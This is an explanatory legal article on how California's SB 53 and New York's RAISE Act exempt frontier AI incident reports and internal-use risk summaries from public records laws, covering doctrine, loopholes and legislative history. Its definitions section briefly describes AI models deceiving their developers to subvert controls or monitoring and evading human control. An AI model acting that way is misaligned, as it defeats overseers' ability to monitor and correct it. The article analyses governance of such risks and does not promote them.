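# Public records exemptions for frontier AI incident reports in California and New York

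## What developers must report, and how public records laws work

California and New York have each passed a law on frontier AI models, the most advanced large, general-purpose systems. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

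Both laws require developers to publish certain documents on their websites. For the biggest companies, these include an account of how they manage catastrophic risks. Reports of serious safety incidents go to a state office instead, as do the biggest companies' summaries of some internal risk assessments.

Anyone may normally request a copy of a document in a state agency's files, and the agency needs a legal reason to refuse. The California and New York legislatures provided one in advance for AI companies' reports of serious incidents, by exempting the reports from state public records law. A journalist, a researcher or a person injured in the incident therefore has no right to obtain the report on request, although the state office may have some room to release it anyway. How much the public loses depends on what the reports contain and on what records law would otherwise have given a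 requester.

### Who must report

The reporting duty falls on a "frontier developer", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420. Definitions* (2026) adopts the same thresholds and almost the same wording.

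All frontier developers must report incidents, whatever their revenue, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. But only large developers must send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, and only they face a civil penalty. A young company that had trained a very large model with investors' money, but had too little revenue to count as a large developer, would therefore be legally required to report an incident but would face no fine under either act for failing to do so.

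The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, also limits the act to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Accredited New York colleges and universities are exempt to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI, and so is Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

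Developers must report a "critical safety incident", a term defined partly by reference to "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (not counting a fall in a company's share price), in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Both legislatures excluded risks from information already available elsewhere in similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from combinations of software in which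 the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Four kinds of event are critical safety incidents, and the list is the same in both states:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine the model's output.)
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
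3. Someone dies or suffers bodily injury because of a loss of control over a frontier model.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if the behavior shows a material increase in catastrophic risk and did not arise in a test meant to provoke it.

The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be a critical safety incident of the first kind. Property damage counts only under the second kind, where the drafting is unclear. A court could read it to require harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, or to accept smaller harm as long as the underlying risk was that large.

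Only the deception clause covers events that precede harm, so it determines whether such events are reportable at all, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They contrast it with the European Union's AI Act, which defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. Before the March 2026 rewrite adopted California's definition, New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

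The clause excludes deception that a developer deliberately provokes in a test designed for that purpose. Deception in ordinary use counts only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The developer makes that judgment first, since nobody else has seen the event.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" slightly more broadly in its whistleblower provisions, which protect employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. That definition also covers models below the computing threshold and thefts of model weights that cause only property damage.

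### What the state receives

An incident report has four required items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, that is, use inside the company.

A developer could satisfy this in a few lines. The list does not include the cause, the number of people hurt, the safeguards that failed or the steps the company took afterward. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. New York could end up with fuller files. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the new office there can write rules on further reporting, including information after an incident. In both states, members of the public can report incidents through the same channel as developers. The state office must review developers'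 reports, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

The other documents are the internal-use risk summaries. AI companies often run their most capable models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, and outsiders have little way of knowing what those models can do. Large frontier developers must therefore send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months, but they keep the assessment itself.

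In California, developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through an online portal at its cybersecurity center. In New York, they will report to an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Receiving office | Cal OES | DFS office |
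| Incident report due | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Internal-use risk summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
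| Maximum civil penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The two incident deadlines also start at different points. California's period begins when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026), New York's can begin earlier, once the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a developer there cannot delay its report until an internal investigation is over. The 24-hour notice is a separate duty. It goes to whichever police force, public safety agency or other authority suits the incident, which may not be the office that collects incident reports.

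Either office may also designate a federal reporting standard that is substantially equivalent or stricter, and a developer may then choose to follow that standard instead. A developer that did so in New York would still have to send the DFS office copies of its federal incident reports. SB 53 does not require this, so Cal OES might hold no report for anyone to request if a developer followed the federal standard.

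The state attorneys general enforce both laws. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and New York's lawmakers stated that the RAISE Act creates no private right of action. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427. Violations* (2026) sets the penalty amounts for New York, which apply to a failure to report an incident as well as to a missing document, a false statement or a breach of the company's own published safety framework. An injured person therefore depends on the attorney general to ask whether a company reported on time.

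### The presumption that records are open

Public records laws let people see government records without giving a reason. California has the California Public Records Act of 1968, and New York has the Freedom of Information Law of 1974, which is article 6 of the state's Public Officers Law. Under both laws, a record is open to the public unless the agency can cite an exemption.

In California the presumption has constitutional force because voters added a right of access to article I, section 3 of the state constitution in 2004, through Proposition 59. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1821 (Pacheco)* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend the Public Records Act, cites the leading modern case, *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (2017). The California Supreme Court held in that case that all public records are open unless the Legislature has expressly provided otherwise, and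 it applied the act even to officials' messages about public business on their personal accounts.

Documents written by private companies can be public records. California's definition covers any writing about the public's business that an agency has prepared, owned, used or retained, so it would cover a company's report about its own model once Cal OES used or retained it. New York's definition, in section 86 of the Public Officers Law, is at least as broad and includes information that an agency merely keeps or holds. Without a special exemption, an AI incident report would therefore be open to the public by default in either state, and the agency would need an ordinary ground, such as trade secrecy, to withhold all or part of it.

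A requester's purpose generally doesn't affect their right to records. In *Farbman & Sons v. New York City Health and Hospitals Corporation* (1984), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, let a contractor use the Freedom of Information Law to get records from the public body it was suing. Someone injured by an AI system would ordinarily have the same right to records as a reporter, whether or not a lawsuit was under way.

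### From request to court

A California agency that receives a public records request has long had ten days to determine whether it has the records and will release them, tell the requester why, and estimate when any disclosable records will be available. It can take up to 14 more days in "unusual circumstances," such as a search across several offices or a very large volume of records. The First Amendment Coalition's *FAC opposes AB 1821* (2026) stresses that the agency need not hand over anything by that deadline. The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that advocates had complained for years of burdensome delays.

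The bill in both of those titles, Assembly Bill 1821, became law in a much reduced form. Assemblymember Blanca Pacheco, a Democrat from Downey, had proposed it to curb malicious and profit-driven requests. The broadest version, in June 2026, would have let agencies charge for search and review time on commercial requests, refuse requests sent by the wrong route, and ask a court to find that a requester had "malicious intent". Wolffe (2026), in *Fierce opposition tanks plan to restrict access to California government records*, reported that Pacheco removed those provisions after an outcry from press and civil liberties groups. The remaining text changed agencies' response deadlines from calendar days to business days. According to CalMatters' *AB 1821* (2026), a bill-tracking page, the measure became chapter 899 of the Statutes of 2026 on 30 September. Since it was not an urgency bill, it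 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Agencies will then have ten business days to give a first answer and may extend that by up to 14 business days. AB 1821 did not change the exemption for AI incident reports, so its only effect on requests for them is that agencies may take a few days longer to refuse.

Under section 7922.000 of California's Government Code, an agency that withholds a record must show either that an express exemption covers it or that, on the facts of the particular case, the public interest in withholding clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must delete that part and release whatever it can reasonably separate. New York's courts apply the same rule. In *Schenectady County SPCA v. Mills* (2011), the Court of Appeals held that an agency may not withhold a whole record if it can black out the exempt information without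 unreasonable difficulty.

A Californian whose request is refused can go straight to the superior court and ask for an order to disclose the record. The judge may inspect the disputed record in private before ruling. A requester who wins recovers costs and reasonable attorney's fees from the agency, which makes it feasible for a small newspaper or an individual to sue.

New York's procedure adds a required appeal within the agency before the requester can sue. The agency has five business days to produce the record, deny the request in writing, or acknowledge it and give an approximate date for a decision. After a denial, the requester has 30 days to appeal, and the agency has ten business days to decide the appeal. The requester can then sue in an article 78 proceeding, the usual means of challenging an official decision in New York. The agency bears the burden of proof in court. If it had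 no reasonable basis for its denial and the requester substantially prevails, the court must award attorney's fees.

### Why courts read exemptions narrowly

Courts in both states resolve doubts in favor of disclosure. Article I, section 3 of the California Constitution requires courts to read a provision broadly if it furthers the right of access and narrowly if it limits that right. New York's rule comes from case law. In *Fink v. Lefkowitz* (1979), the Court of Appeals allowed agencies to withhold only material that falls squarely within an exemption. In *Gould v. New York City Police Department* (1996), it rejected the department's blanket refusal to release a class of police reports and required a specific justification for anything the department withheld.

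Unlike New York's constitution, California's also requires the Legislature to adopt findings when it limits the right of access by statute. The findings must demonstrate the interest being protected and the need to protect it. This requirement applies even to small changes. Lawmakers attached findings to AB 1821, which did little more than exclude weekends and holidays from a deadline. The findings for SB 53 are in section 6 of the act.

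Reading an exemption narrowly helps a requester when its wording is uncertain, or when an agency tries to stretch a general category such as "investigative records" to cover something new. It helps much less when lawmakers have named the document. Both AI laws exempt "a report of a critical safety incident" submitted to the state office, and even the strictest reading of that phrase covers the developer's report. The duty to release the harmless parts of a record is limited in a similar way. If an exemption covers only sensitive information, the agency can remove that information and release the rest, but if it covers the whole report, there may be nothing left to release. Requesters are more likely to succeed when they seek documents that discuss an incident but are not the report itself.

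### Exempt and confidential

"Exempt" and "confidential" have different meanings in records law, though people often use them interchangeably. An agency may refuse to release an exempt record, but some law forbids it to release a confidential one.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee distinguishes records that agencies may not disclose from records that are "permissively exempt". An agency may release permissively exempt information when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in withholding it. For these records, the committee relies on *CBS, Inc. v. Block* (1986), in which the California Supreme Court ordered the Los Angeles County sheriff to let a broadcaster see applications for licenses to carry concealed weapons. New York's Court of Appeals took a similar view the same year in *Capital Newspapers v. Burns*, which described the exemptions in the state's Freedom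 of Information Law as allowing agencies to withhold records but not requiring them to.

The distinction also affects what a company can do to stop a release. In *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012), a California appeals court allowed a person to sue to stop an agency from disclosing a record, known as a reverse Public Records Act case. Such a suit succeeds only if another law prohibits the disclosure. A company that could show only that an exemption applies would lose, because the agency may choose to waive the exemption.

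Both AI laws use the word "exempt" for incident reports. Under that word alone, Cal OES and the DFS office can choose whether to release a report, unless a separate duty of secrecy applies, such as one covering trade secrets. Internal-use risk summaries have more protection. Both offices must provide a way to submit them "confidentially" and must take precautions to limit access to staff who need or are authorized to see them. Posting a summary online would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

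Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page for the reporting portal, invites developers and the public to "confidentially submit" both incident reports and internal-use summaries, although SB 53 applies that word only to the summaries. This wording may affect what companies expect, but it probably does not change the legal status of an incident report. In *San Gabriel Tribune v. Superior Court* (1983), a California appeals court held that a city could not make a public record private by promising confidentiality to the waste company that supplied it. New York's Court of Appeals reached the same result a year later in *Washington Post v. New York State Insurance Department*, which concerned minutes that insurance companies had given their regulator. That regulator has since become part of the Department of Financial Services, which will start receiving AI incident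 reports in January.

Under section 7921.505 of California's Government Code, an agency that chooses to release an exempt record to one member of the public generally waives the exemption and can no longer withhold the record from others. This prevents officials from giving a document to a friendly reporter and refusing it to a critical one. An agency does not waive an exemption by producing a record in a legal proceeding, or by sharing it with another government agency that agrees to keep it confidential. In *Ardon v. City of Los Angeles* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that a city also had not waived its privilege when it accidentally gave privileged papers to a requester's lawyer. The section covers the main exemptions in the Public Records Act and "other similar provisions of law", which could well include the exemption in SB 53, though the section does not name it.

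New York's Freedom of Information Law has no matching section, and its courts have decided the question case by case. In *Moore v. Santucci* (1989), for instance, an appeals court held that witness statements, which a prosecutor could normally withhold, lost that protection once they were used in open court.

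## California's exemption, clause by clause

Subdivision (f) of section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, a single sentence, exempts three classes of record from the California Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents submitted to Cal OES, reports of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and covered employee reports. Most documents that people are likely to request clearly fall into one of these classes. No court appears to have interpreted the subdivision yet, so its application to borderline documents is untested.

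### Incident reports

The first class mainly covers the report that a frontier developer must file within 15 days. It almost certainly also covers an amended report, which a developer may file when it learns more, because the same section provides for it.

Members of the public use the same portal as developers, and their reports are probably exempt too. The exemption requires that a report was submitted to Cal OES and that this was done "pursuant to this section", and neither condition depends on who wrote it. Elsewhere, the section requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but lets it choose whether to review those from the public. Subdivision (f) doesn't distinguish between the two groups, which suggests that lawmakers meant to cover both. The exemption limits only what a requester can demand from the state, so a person who reports an incident may still publish their own account of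 it.

The exemption covers a report "of a critical safety incident", but many reports from the public will describe something else. Suppose a user writes to Cal OES that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. On a strict reading, the message is exempt only if the events meet the statutory definition. The same applies when a developer reports an event out of caution and later concludes that it did not qualify. Cal OES could then refuse a request under subdivision (f) only by taking the position that the incident met the definition, and that position would itself be newsworthy. The office would probably argue instead that the exemption covers any report submitted as a critical safety incident. That reading is more workable, and the required contents of a report support it, since the person reporting must explain why the incident qualifies.

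Cal OES would have a second ground for refusing. Under *Government Code section 7923.600*, the Public Records Act does not require disclosure of "records of complaints to" the attorney general, Cal OES, or any state or local police agency. A message from a member of the public about harm done by a company's model looks much like a complaint.

Because of a drafting flaw, the exemption may not cover voluntary reports about smaller models. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models, meaning broadly trained, general-purpose models below the computing threshold. But all four parts of its definition of a critical safety incident depend on a frontier model, either directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk. Read literally, an incident involving a smaller model can never be a critical safety incident,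 so a report about one can never be exempt. A court might well reject that reading because it would make the encouragement meaningless, and courts try to give effect to every part of a statute. However, the state constitution requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly, so a company considering a voluntary report cannot be sure the exemption would apply. If it did not, the company would have to rely on the ordinary protection for trade secrets, and Cal OES on the complaint exemption or the general balancing test.

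The clearest gap in the exemption is the 24-hour warning of imminent danger. Subdivision (f) covers only what reaches Cal OES, so it doesn't cover a warning sent to a city police department. Section 7923.600 lets the department withhold records of its investigations, but according to a 2019 digest by the California Legislature, police must generally make public certain facts about complaints and requests for assistance, including victims' names, unless releasing an item would endanger someone involved in the investigation. If a developer's warning counts as a complaint or a request for assistance, a reporter who asked the right department might learn that an AI company had called for help, and roughly why, even though the company's report to Cal OES on the same event would stay exempt.

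If the developer sent its warning to Cal OES, which is arguably a public safety agency, the exemption would probably apply. If the warning went to the FBI, California's records law would not apply, and a requester would have to use the federal Freedom of Information Act.

It is also unclear whether the exemption covers correspondence that follows a report. The law requires so little in a report that Cal OES will often have to ask what went wrong, and the developer may answer by email rather than in a report. The developer can avoid this uncertainty by sending the new information as an amended report.

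### Internal-use summaries and the need-to-know rule

The second class covers what subdivision (f) calls "a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use". The section that creates the duty requires a "summary of any assessment", which must be the same document. The digest printed at the front of the California Legislature's text refers to catastrophic risk from "internet use", a misprint with no legal effect.

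The exemption probably does not cover everything a large developer may send Cal OES about internal use. A developer that chooses a reporting schedule other than quarterly must tell Cal OES in writing and send written updates, and those letters are hard to describe as reports of assessments. Someone who obtained them could learn which companies report less often than quarterly and compare the schedules with the companies' model release dates. Each company's published safety framework must also describe how it assesses and manages the risk from internal use. The public can therefore read how a company assesses that risk, and possibly how often it reports, but not the results.

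Subdivision (b)(2) requires Cal OES to do what it can to limit access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to employees whose work requires it, and to protect those reports from unauthorized access. Unlike the exemption, this need-to-know rule also restricts the agency's own employees. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for incident reports or employee reports.

The rule could also matter in court if a developer sued to stop a release. The developer would have a strong argument that subdivision (b)(2) forbids Cal OES from releasing the developer's internal-use summaries. To stop the release of an ordinary incident report, the developer would have to find a prohibition somewhere else, such as in trade secret law.

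It is less clear whether the need-to-know rule covers incident reports about internal use. Every incident report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. If it was, the report relates to internal use in the ordinary sense of the phrase. But if the rule applied, Cal OES would have to limit access to a report of an incident inside a company more strictly than access to a report of the same incident among the company's customers. The narrower reading, that the rule covers only summaries, is probably better because lawmakers placed the rule directly after the duty to let developers submit summaries confidentially.

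Developers submit the summaries through the Cal OES portal, where the office also promises confidentiality to anyone who reports an incident. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page that makes this promise, does not mention the Public Records Act or explain what "confidentially" means, so the chatbot user in the earlier example may have less protection than the page implies.

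### Covered employee reports

The third class consists of reports that SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect. A covered employee, meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Only a report to the attorney general would normally give a California agency a record. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, accordingly describes the exempt records as whistleblower reports to the attorney general. The statute is broader. It specifies Cal OES for incident reports but no office for employee reports, so a copy of an employee report in another state agency's files would probably be exempt too.

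The clause does not cover reports from other workers. Lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions in September 2025, so a letter to the attorney general from a red-teamer (an outside tester who tries to make a model misbehave) is not a covered employee report. A letter from a salesperson at the company is not one either. The attorney general could still treat both letters as complaints under section 7923.600. The Labor Code adds a stricter rule for anyone who uses the office's whistleblower hotline. The office must keep the information confidential during its initial review, including the identities of the caller and the employer.

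### Records the clause leaves out

Subdivision (f) exempts particular reports, not all information about AI incidents, so the ordinary rules govern everything else in the state's files.

Cal OES's own work is the largest category. Staff who review a report will presumably write assessments, emails and briefing notes, none of which is a report submitted to Cal OES. To withhold them, the office would probably turn first to section 7923.600, which also covers "investigations conducted by" Cal OES, its intelligence information and its security procedures. In *Haynie v. Superior Court* (2001), the California Supreme Court limited the investigation exemption to inquiries into whether someone has broken the law or may do so, and into the circumstances of a violation. An incident review probably does not qualify, because SB 53 requires Cal OES to review incident reports but leaves enforcement to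 the attorney general. An analyst working out how a model got around its monitoring is studying a safety failure that may not involve a violation. The intelligence exemption is a better fit for notes on, say, a foreign group that stole model weights. Another state law already treats Cal OES as a law enforcement organization so that some of its staff can receive criminal intelligence.

If no express exemption fits, the office has to rely on the balancing test in *California Government Code § 7922.000* (2021). An agency can meet this test with good evidence, as San Diego County did in *Voice of San Diego v. Superior Court*. The county had refused to release the exact names and addresses of places with disease outbreaks. Its public health officer, Dr. Wilma Wooten, stated in a declaration that releasing them would make people less willing to cooperate with contact tracers. Nobody contradicted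 her evidence, and the appeals court sided with the county.

Cal OES could offer a similar declaration about AI companies, but it would be more persuasive for information they volunteer, such as detailed answers to follow-up questions, than for information they must report by law.

If a memo copies passages from an exempt report, Cal OES would surely argue that it can black out those passages, since otherwise a requester could get around the exemption by asking for the memo instead of the report. A court would probably agree, but Cal OES would still have to release the rest of the memo unless another exemption applied.

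The number of reports received is probably the easiest information to get, because a count is not itself a report and does not on its own disclose a trade secret or vulnerability. The main obstacle is that the Public Records Act gives access to existing records and does not generally require an agency to create new ones, so a requester would do better to ask for the portal's log than for the number of reports. Cal OES might object that so few companies train frontier models that even a monthly count would hint at which one had an incident. It might also point to the annual summary it must produce from 1 January 2027, but planning to publish information later does not exempt it from disclosure now.

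Cal OES already publishes incident data in another field, hazardous materials. Its instructions for requesters, *Public Records Act Request*, begin by directing anyone who wants records of those incidents to a searchable database of spill reports.

The attorney general's enforcement files have the strongest ordinary protection. Section 7923.600 covers that office's investigations, and an inquiry into whether a developer broke SB 53 is an investigation even under the narrow reading in *Haynie*. In *Williams v. Superior Court* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that the exemption for law enforcement investigatory files continues after the investigation ends.

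Documents that the attorney general obtains by subpoena may have further protection. These could include full internal risk assessments, which companies otherwise keep to themselves. The California Attorney General's *Return to Order to Show Cause By Way of Answer to Petition* (2023), a brief in a dispute over police records, argues that section 11183 of the Government Code requires the office to keep documents from investigative subpoenas confidential. The office had to reconcile that argument with Senate Bill 1421, a 2018 law that opened certain police records to the public. No comparable law opens AI enforcement files, so the argument would be easier to make for them.

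### No end date and no balancing test

The strength of the public interest does not affect a requester's right to a record in one of the three classes. Subdivision (f) requires Cal OES to show only that the record belongs to one of those classes, whereas section 7922.000 would require it to justify a refusal on the facts of the case. A judge who inspected a disputed report in private would check what kind of report it was, not what harm its release might do. A report of an incident that killed 60 people is exempt on the same terms as a report of a model's deception that hurt nobody, and it stays exempt even after the company fixes the flaw or publishes its own account.

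The exemption also does not expire, so an AI incident report from 2026 could still be exempt in 2046. California has set time limits for other sensitive records. *AB 748* (2018) lets police withhold a video or audio recording of a critical incident, such as a police shooting, for 45 days if releasing it would substantially interfere with an investigation, and requires further justification to withhold it longer.

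Lawmakers also exempted the reports from the entire Public Records Act, not just from its duty to disclose. Read literally, the clause would exempt them from the act's other rules, including the one against selective release, so Cal OES could show a report to one requester and refuse the rest. A court would probably hesitate to read the clause that way, since the committee analyses contain no sign that lawmakers intended it.

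### How the clause took shape

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The earlier bill also had records exemptions, but for different documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to give the attorney general access to their safety protocols and auditors' reports, and would have exempted the attorney general's copies from public disclosure. Developers would still have had to publish redacted versions of both.

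SB 1047 had no exemption for incident reports, which were due within 72 hours, or for employee complaints. The attorney general or the labor commissioner could have published a complaint, after removing sensitive material, if they concluded that doing so would serve the public interest. SB 53, as enacted, exempts both incident reports and employee complaints, and it does not require anyone to publish a redacted version of either.

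The exemption was a late addition to SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, summarizes the bill as it stood on 8 July and lists no exemption. Under that version, incident reports would have gone to the attorney general, and large developers would have published their assessments of internal-use risk on their own websites, with redactions where necessary. Wiener then agreed to committee amendments that included the first version of subdivision (f). That version exempted incident reports, employee reports, and summaries of the independent audits that the amendments would have required from 2030.

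The committee did not discuss the new exemption, and the synopsis at the front of its analysis covers the main amendments, from capability thresholds to penalties, without mentioning it. In the longer commentary, the committee worried that other decision-makers might overlook serious risks if only the attorney general saw incident reports. Its remedy was an annual summary and a power to share reports with other officials. The committee seems to have assumed that the public would not see the reports themselves, although the 8 July text, as summarized, contained nothing to prevent this.

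In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still favored publishing internal-use assessments. It called publication particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, and because publication would help "the public to better understand and prepare for potential risks". By 5 September, the Legislature had replaced publication with summaries sent to Cal OES and had added the summaries to the exemption. In its September analysis, the committee listed this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". It repeated that risks may emerge before release, but now gave this as a reason for informing Cal OES.

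The September text also dropped the audits, so the exemption no longer covered audit summaries. It directed incident reports to Cal OES instead of the attorney general.

| Record | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 on 8 July 2025 | SB 53 with the July committee amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt | Exempt |
| Internal-use risk assessments | No separate reporting duty | Developer publishes them | Developer publishes them | Developer sends the state a summary, which is exempt |
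| Employee reports | No exemption; officials may publish | No exemption | Exempt | Exempt |
| Audit documents | State's copy exempt; developer publishes a redacted version | No audit requirement | Summary exempt | No audit requirement |

Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident in the same period. The July amendments would have required developers to report any theft of model weights and the first time a model crossed a danger threshold they had set. Under the final text, neither event is reportable by itself, so the state may have no record to withhold.

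The arguments the committee reproduced contain no objection to the exemption. Industry opponents wanted more protection for company information. In September the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet called quarterly internal-use summaries unnecessary and warned that, without "ironclad safeguards", criminals and foreign adversaries might obtain them. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists more than 40 supporters of the bill and eight opponents, none of them a press freedom or public records organization. The office's nine-point summary of the bill leaves out the exemption.

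The lack of protest from open-government groups is weak evidence that they approved. The September text appeared on the 5th, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered it on the 11th, and the Assembly passed it 45–7 on the 12th. The committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The Senate had voted 37–0 in May, before the bill contained an exemption. Press groups did mobilize in 2026 against AB 1821, which threatened records requests of every kind.

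### Requests so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone requesting SB 53 records, of Cal OES refusing such a request, or of a lawsuit over the exemption. A request may have gone unreported, since a refusal letter goes only to the requester. Cal OES states in its general instructions that it "may refuse" to disclose exempt records, which is consistent with the view that it can choose to release them.

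A request for the incident reports would probably fail and reveal little about the exemption's scope. A request for the portal's log, or for the letters in which companies set their reporting schedules, would test that scope better. Cal OES would have to release those records, cite a different exemption, or argue that subdivision (f) covers more than the reports it lists. If it withheld them, the requester could ask a judge to decide.

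## New York's exemption and how it differs

New York's lawmakers first passed the RAISE Act with an incident-reporting requirement but no public records exemption. They added an exemption nine months later, when they rewrote the act to follow California's law. The exemption includes a cross-reference that doesn't seem to fit.

### The bill that passed in June 2025

The Legislature passed the original bill on 12 June 2025, according to the bill tracker Open States. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces its text. The bill applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such training. Before deploying a frontier model, a company had to write a "safety and security protocol" explaining how it tested the model, protected it from theft and reduced the risk of mass harm. It then had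 to publish a copy, but could black out passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or the privacy of employees and customers, or because another law restricted the information.

State officials could see more of the protocol than the public could. If the attorney general or the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services asked for it, the company could redact only what federal law required. Companies also had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, but they didn't have to publish those records or send them to the state.

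The earlier bill required developers to report safety incidents to the same two agencies within 72 hours. Many incidents could qualify without anyone being hurt, such as the theft of model weights, the critical failure of a safety control, or a model acting without a user's request. Such an event was reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of harm on the scale of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state's files would therefore have included near misses that the final law does not require anyone to report.

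The bill had no records exemption of its own, so an agency could have withheld an incident report only on the Freedom of Information Law's ordinary grounds, such as trade secrecy or interference with an investigation.

Governor Hochul received the bill on 9 December 2025, after California had enacted SB 53, and signed it ten days later. By its own terms, the act took effect 90 days after she signed it, on 19 March 2026. On 27 March, Hochul signed the rewrite, which postponed the start to January 2027. New York therefore technically had an incident-reporting law without a records exemption for about a week, and any incident report a developer filed in that time would have been an ordinary public record.

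### The March 2026 rewrite

New York governors often sign a bill after legislative leaders agree to pass specific changes to it later, called a chapter amendment. Hochul objected in her memorandum on signing the RAISE Act that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Although that objection did not concern public records, the amendment repealed the 2025 text entirely and replaced it with an article based largely on SB 53, including its public records exemption.

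The rewrite requires developers to publish more in some respects. Every frontier developer must now post a transparency report with each new model. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. The 2025 bill did not require any explanation for redactions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

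The attorney general no longer has an express right to demand a nearly complete safety protocol. Incident reports now go to the DFS office, and the public has no right to see them.

The Legislature's findings give different purposes for published documents and incident reports. In the official text of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lawmakers found that mandatory disclosures were needed to inform "the government and the public". In the next finding, on incident reporting, they mentioned only informing public authorities and helping the government monitor threats. This difference is consistent with the exemption but doesn't explain it, and New York's constitution, unlike California's, doesn't require lawmakers to give an explanation.

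### What subdivision 6 exempts

The main exemption, section 1422(6) of the General Business Law, covers critical safety incident reports submitted "pursuant to this section" and reports of internal-use risk assessments. As in California, it has no end date and applies regardless of how strong the public interest in a report is.

New York's exemption for incident reports closely follows California's wording and has much the same limits. It probably covers a report from a member of the public if the events meet the statutory definition. It does not cover a 24-hour warning that a developer sends directly to the police. It should cover the copies of federal incident reports that developers must send the DFS office if they choose to follow a federal standard, because that duty is in the same section.

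However, the two states' general records laws differ, and this could matter more than the wording of the exemptions. California lets Cal OES withhold complaints, and lets any agency withhold a record when the public interest clearly favors secrecy. New York's Freedom of Information Law has no general exemption for complaints and no catch-all public-interest balancing test, so the DFS office must find a listed ground for each refusal.

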